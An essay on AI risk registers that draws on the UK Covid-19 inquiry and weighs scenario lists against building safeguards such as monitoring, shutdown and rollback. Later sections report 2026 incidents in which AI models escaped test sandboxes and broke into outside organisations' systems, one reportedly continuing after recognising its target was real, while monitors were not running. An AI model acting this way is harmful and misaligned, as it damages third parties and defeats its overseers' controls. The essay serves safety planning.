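In the passage that East Devon Watch reproduces, Hallett accepts that no plan can be fully comprehensive but argues that scenarios help leaders react faster. Her argument applies at least as well to AI. Ministers had most of February 2020 to respond to the coronavirus, whereas an AI agent could do its damage over a weekend, leaving very little time to devise a response.

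Ministers also rank AI risks informally. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked Narayan, the AI minister, about a warning of human extinction, he said he took it seriously but was much more focused on cybersecurity. He was also concerned about biochemical risks and about models that go beyond their instructions, though he thought getting from there to extinction took some large logical steps. His order may well be right, but a department that followed it would build its defences against cyberattacks first and might never get to the other risks.

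### Why AI may be different

Hallett could point to earlier coronavirus outbreaks when she called a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. AI has no record of past catastrophes to sample from, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers usually rely on such a record to estimate risks. According to PreventionWeb's *UK Covid-19 inquiry*, Hallett wanted officials to evaluate "a wider range of actual risks", but people who assess AI disagree about which risks are actual.

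Developers can also prevent harm at its source, by not training a model or by switching off one they have trained. No British official could have stopped a virus from infecting the first person in another country. In its framework, OpenAI commits to halting development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it keeps this commitment, it can prevent a disaster without knowing exactly how the model would have caused one.

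Long lists have a drawback too, because they leave fewer people to work on each risk. OpenAI set a high minimum for severe harm so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size. Each tracked area needs automated tests and sometimes slower expert studies, including laboratory work. If a company had 12 people for this work, it could assign four to each of three risks, but only half of one person's time to each of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate.

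These are good reasons not to copy Hallett's recommendation mechanically. But the lack of a historical record is also a reason to vary the scenarios more, because nobody can be confident of having picked the right few. Companies have also begun to publish near misses, so some record now exists. The chair of the Royal Academy of Engineering's review says that openness about near misses has helped make engineering safer.

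Prevention at the source depends on every developer that could cause the harm. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Customers have even less control. A hospital that has organised its work around a developer's model can prepare for faults in the model but can't prevent them.

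The problem of attention, which is essentially Hammond's argument about the secretariat's capacity, is harder to answer. The best reply is again to choose scenarios that call for different safeguards. Twenty scenarios that all require better filters on users' requests would take a lot of time and add very little protection.

### Starting from safeguards

Emergency planners use "capability" to mean what responders can do, such as detect a fault, shut a model down, roll back to an earlier version or coordinate the organisations affected, whereas AI companies use it to mean what a model can do. An AI company could build these response capabilities first and worry less about which scenario will occur. A shutdown works whether a model is helping a criminal or ignoring its operator, so the company does not have to decide which is more likely.

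The idea has support in government and industry. The Royal Academy of Engineering backed the UK's pilot of an assessment based on preparedness because it thought this focus would help drive action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage. The company contains models during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

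OpenAI has also quantified one of these safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. The UK never had such a figure for contact tracing on a pandemic scale.

However, the 35 seconds covers only the last step, the shutdown itself. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, an hour could pass before anyone gives the instruction. The shutdown would then take up about 1% of the total, so halving it would save almost no time. Planners can't tell whether an hour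 is acceptable until they have imagined how fast an incident could spread.

They also need a scenario to see who else has to act. A developer might shut down a faulty model in seconds and leave thousands of customers unable to work.

### Four invented scenarios and six safeguards

A hypothetical AI risk register lists four scenarios. In the first, a novice uses a model to help make a biological weapon. In the second, criminals use AI to attack one hospital group. In the third, an agent escapes its operator's control at a single company. In the fourth, a popular model manipulates voters across the country.

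The ratings below are invented. They show the scale at which each safeguard has to work: 0 means the scenario doesn't require it, 1 means at one organisation, 2 means across one sector, and 3 means across the country. The last column is for an event that isn't on the register, in which a widely used model that hospitals, banks and electricity companies all depend on starts giving wrong answers after an update.

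| Safeguard (all ratings invented) | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control of one system | Mass manipulation | Largest listed demand | Unlisted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on harmful requests | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shutdown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Incident response | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
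| Backup for services that rely on the model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A company that prepared for all four scenarios would have five of the six safeguards at the scale the unlisted failure requires. It would fall short on the sixth, backup, because the listed scenarios call for backup at only one organisation at a time. Backup could mean another supplier's model, older software, or staff who still know how to do the job by hand. The UK had the same kind of gap in contact tracing, which it had listed only for a small outbreak.

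The size of the shortfall depends on numbers that the ratings don't include. Suppose 300 organisations use the model and a specialist team can move five of them to a backup each day. The last one would wait 60 days. If they all switched to the same backup supplier, it might not cope with the extra demand.

Shutdown and rollback could make the gap look smaller than it is. Rollback would solve the problem within hours if the update had caused it, but an old, unnoticed fault could be in the earlier version too. Shutdown would stop the wrong answers but would also cut off every service that had no backup.

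The incident response row also has a weakness, because it combines medical and technical response. It scores 3 because a biological attack could require a nationwide response, but the doctors and public health staff who dealt with an outbreak could not repair a bank's software. If the planners split the row in two, technical response would score no higher than 2 in the listed scenarios, and they would find a second gap. The results of any assessment that starts from capabilities depend on how finely the planners divide them.

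The planners could close the main gap without adding a fifth scenario by changing the cyberattack so that the criminals disable a model used in many sectors. The demand for backup would then rise from 1 to 3.

I chose these ratings to produce a gap, so they are no evidence that any real register has one.

However, OpenAI's criteria show how a real register could miss this event. The company tracks dangers that arise from what a model can do, but this harm would come from how many organisations depend on the model, so even a fairly weak one could cause it. The event might also fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be impossible without frontier AI, since a fault at a large cloud computing provider can already interrupt many services at once.

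### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained access to outside organisations' systems. According to Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also reported deceptive and harmful behaviour by the two companies' models in testing.

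OpenAI had listed something very close to this. In the cybersecurity entry of its Preparedness Framework, it warned that a model able to work alone for long periods might bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) or monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, includes a model that evades its developer's controls under loss of control. It also includes conduct by a model that would be theft if a person did it. But the company called most of its levels for this risk "exploratory". The severe harms it had in mind included more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and nothing on that scale happened in July.

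It is disputed whether the entry had produced the right safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use at that level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that critics had accused the company in February of skipping these safeguards for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that they applied only to models that could work alone for long periods, an ability the earlier model had not shown. The framework includes this condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so either reading is possible. OpenAI's argument was much weaker by July, because the models had reportedly operated on their own for days.

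OpenAI could also argue that a test is not a "deployment". That may be a correct reading of the text, but excluding tests is where the planning failed. The company had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's existing monitors did not run on these tests and that staff did not properly escalate warning signs they had seen in May.

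A longer list would therefore have done little for OpenAI, which had described the danger and built monitors but did not use them in the tests where the danger appeared. The UK made a similar mistake when it listed contact tracing for a small outbreak but did not build enough capacity even for that. The warnings that were not escalated also resemble what happened after Exercise Alice, when the health department did not assign the agreed actions to anyone.

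Anthropic's incidents better support the view that a scenario was missing. Its staff told the models they had no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. OpenAI's framework covers malicious users and misaligned models separately, but an obedient model with false information fits neither category. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for the company, and one older model continued after recognising that its target was real. Still, a planner who had considered only criminals and disobedient models could easily have overlooked a badly configured test.

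Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk, and says it needs to change how it models such threats. It thinks the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Detection was also poor. The earliest incidents date from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. Anthropic's staff found all three incidents by the day after they began looking.

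In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

A few weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time and said this required stronger safeguards. This is good evidence that a listed threshold can lead to action. But OpenAI made the decision just after a public embarrassment, so the incident may have mattered as much as the list, much as real outbreaks did more than any document to prepare South Korea and Taiwan. The first changes were also not enough. On 26 September, two days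 before Ahmed's article, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped another sandbox and that the company was pausing training again.

### Questions for a register

Readers can first ask what each scenario in a risk register stands for. An entry called "cyberattack" might represent a criminal using a chatbot, an AI agent that breaks out of a test, or both. The author should be able to name a few other events the scenario is meant to cover and show that they call for the same safeguards at the same scale, which British officials never did for influenza.

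It also matters whether the stated harm assumes that safeguards work. OpenAI measures what a model can do with its refusals almost entirely removed, then takes safeguards into account when it decides whether to release the model. Both measurements are useful if they are clearly labelled. In pandemic planning, officials could calculate 820,000 deaths from unmitigated influenza on paper, without exposing anyone to the virus. But a company has to run an AI model to measure it without safeguards, and in July doing so caused harm.

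A good register records what it excludes and why. OpenAI does this fairly well. It moved nuclear weapons to its research list partly because nobody can study the risk properly without classified information, and it explains why it dropped persuasion. But reasons go out of date. For example, OpenAI put long-range autonomy on the research list in April 2025 because its account of the danger was not yet mature enough, and fifteen months later its models worked unsupervised for days. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends basing how often each risk is reviewed on how quickly it changes, instead of using fixed intervals. For AI, that probably means a review after every major model.

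The most practical question is which capability each entry requires. "Monitoring" is too vague. The register should specify which models to monitor, at what stages, how quickly somebody must respond and who has the authority to stop the work. If two entries require exactly the same things, one of them could be replaced by a scenario that requires something else.

Finally, somebody outside the organisation should be able to challenge the list. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the descriptions of each danger and may ask for independent opinions, but company leaders make the final decisions on its recommendations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. This is an improvement, although showing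 that a safeguard works against a listed danger does not show whether the list is missing others. The final chapter of Hallett's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has a section on red teams, groups whose job is to find faults in other people's plans. An AI company could give such a group the right to propose entries and publish the company's replies.

If each of the five questions took two working days per entry, a register with four entries would need 40 working days and one with 24 would need 240, more than a year's work for one person. A company that repeated the exercise for six major models a year would need six times as long. Publishing the full register could also show attackers which safeguards are missing. Outside assessors can review the sensitive parts instead, but they need secure access and rules on conflicts of interest and on what they may publish.

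Acting on the answers takes far more time and computing than asking the questions. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it has also accepted delays to its research. A competitor that asked no questions would avoid both, at least until something went wrong. An organisation with time for only one question should probably ask which capability each entry funds and where that capability operates. Before July, that would have meant asking OpenAI whether its monitors ran during tests.
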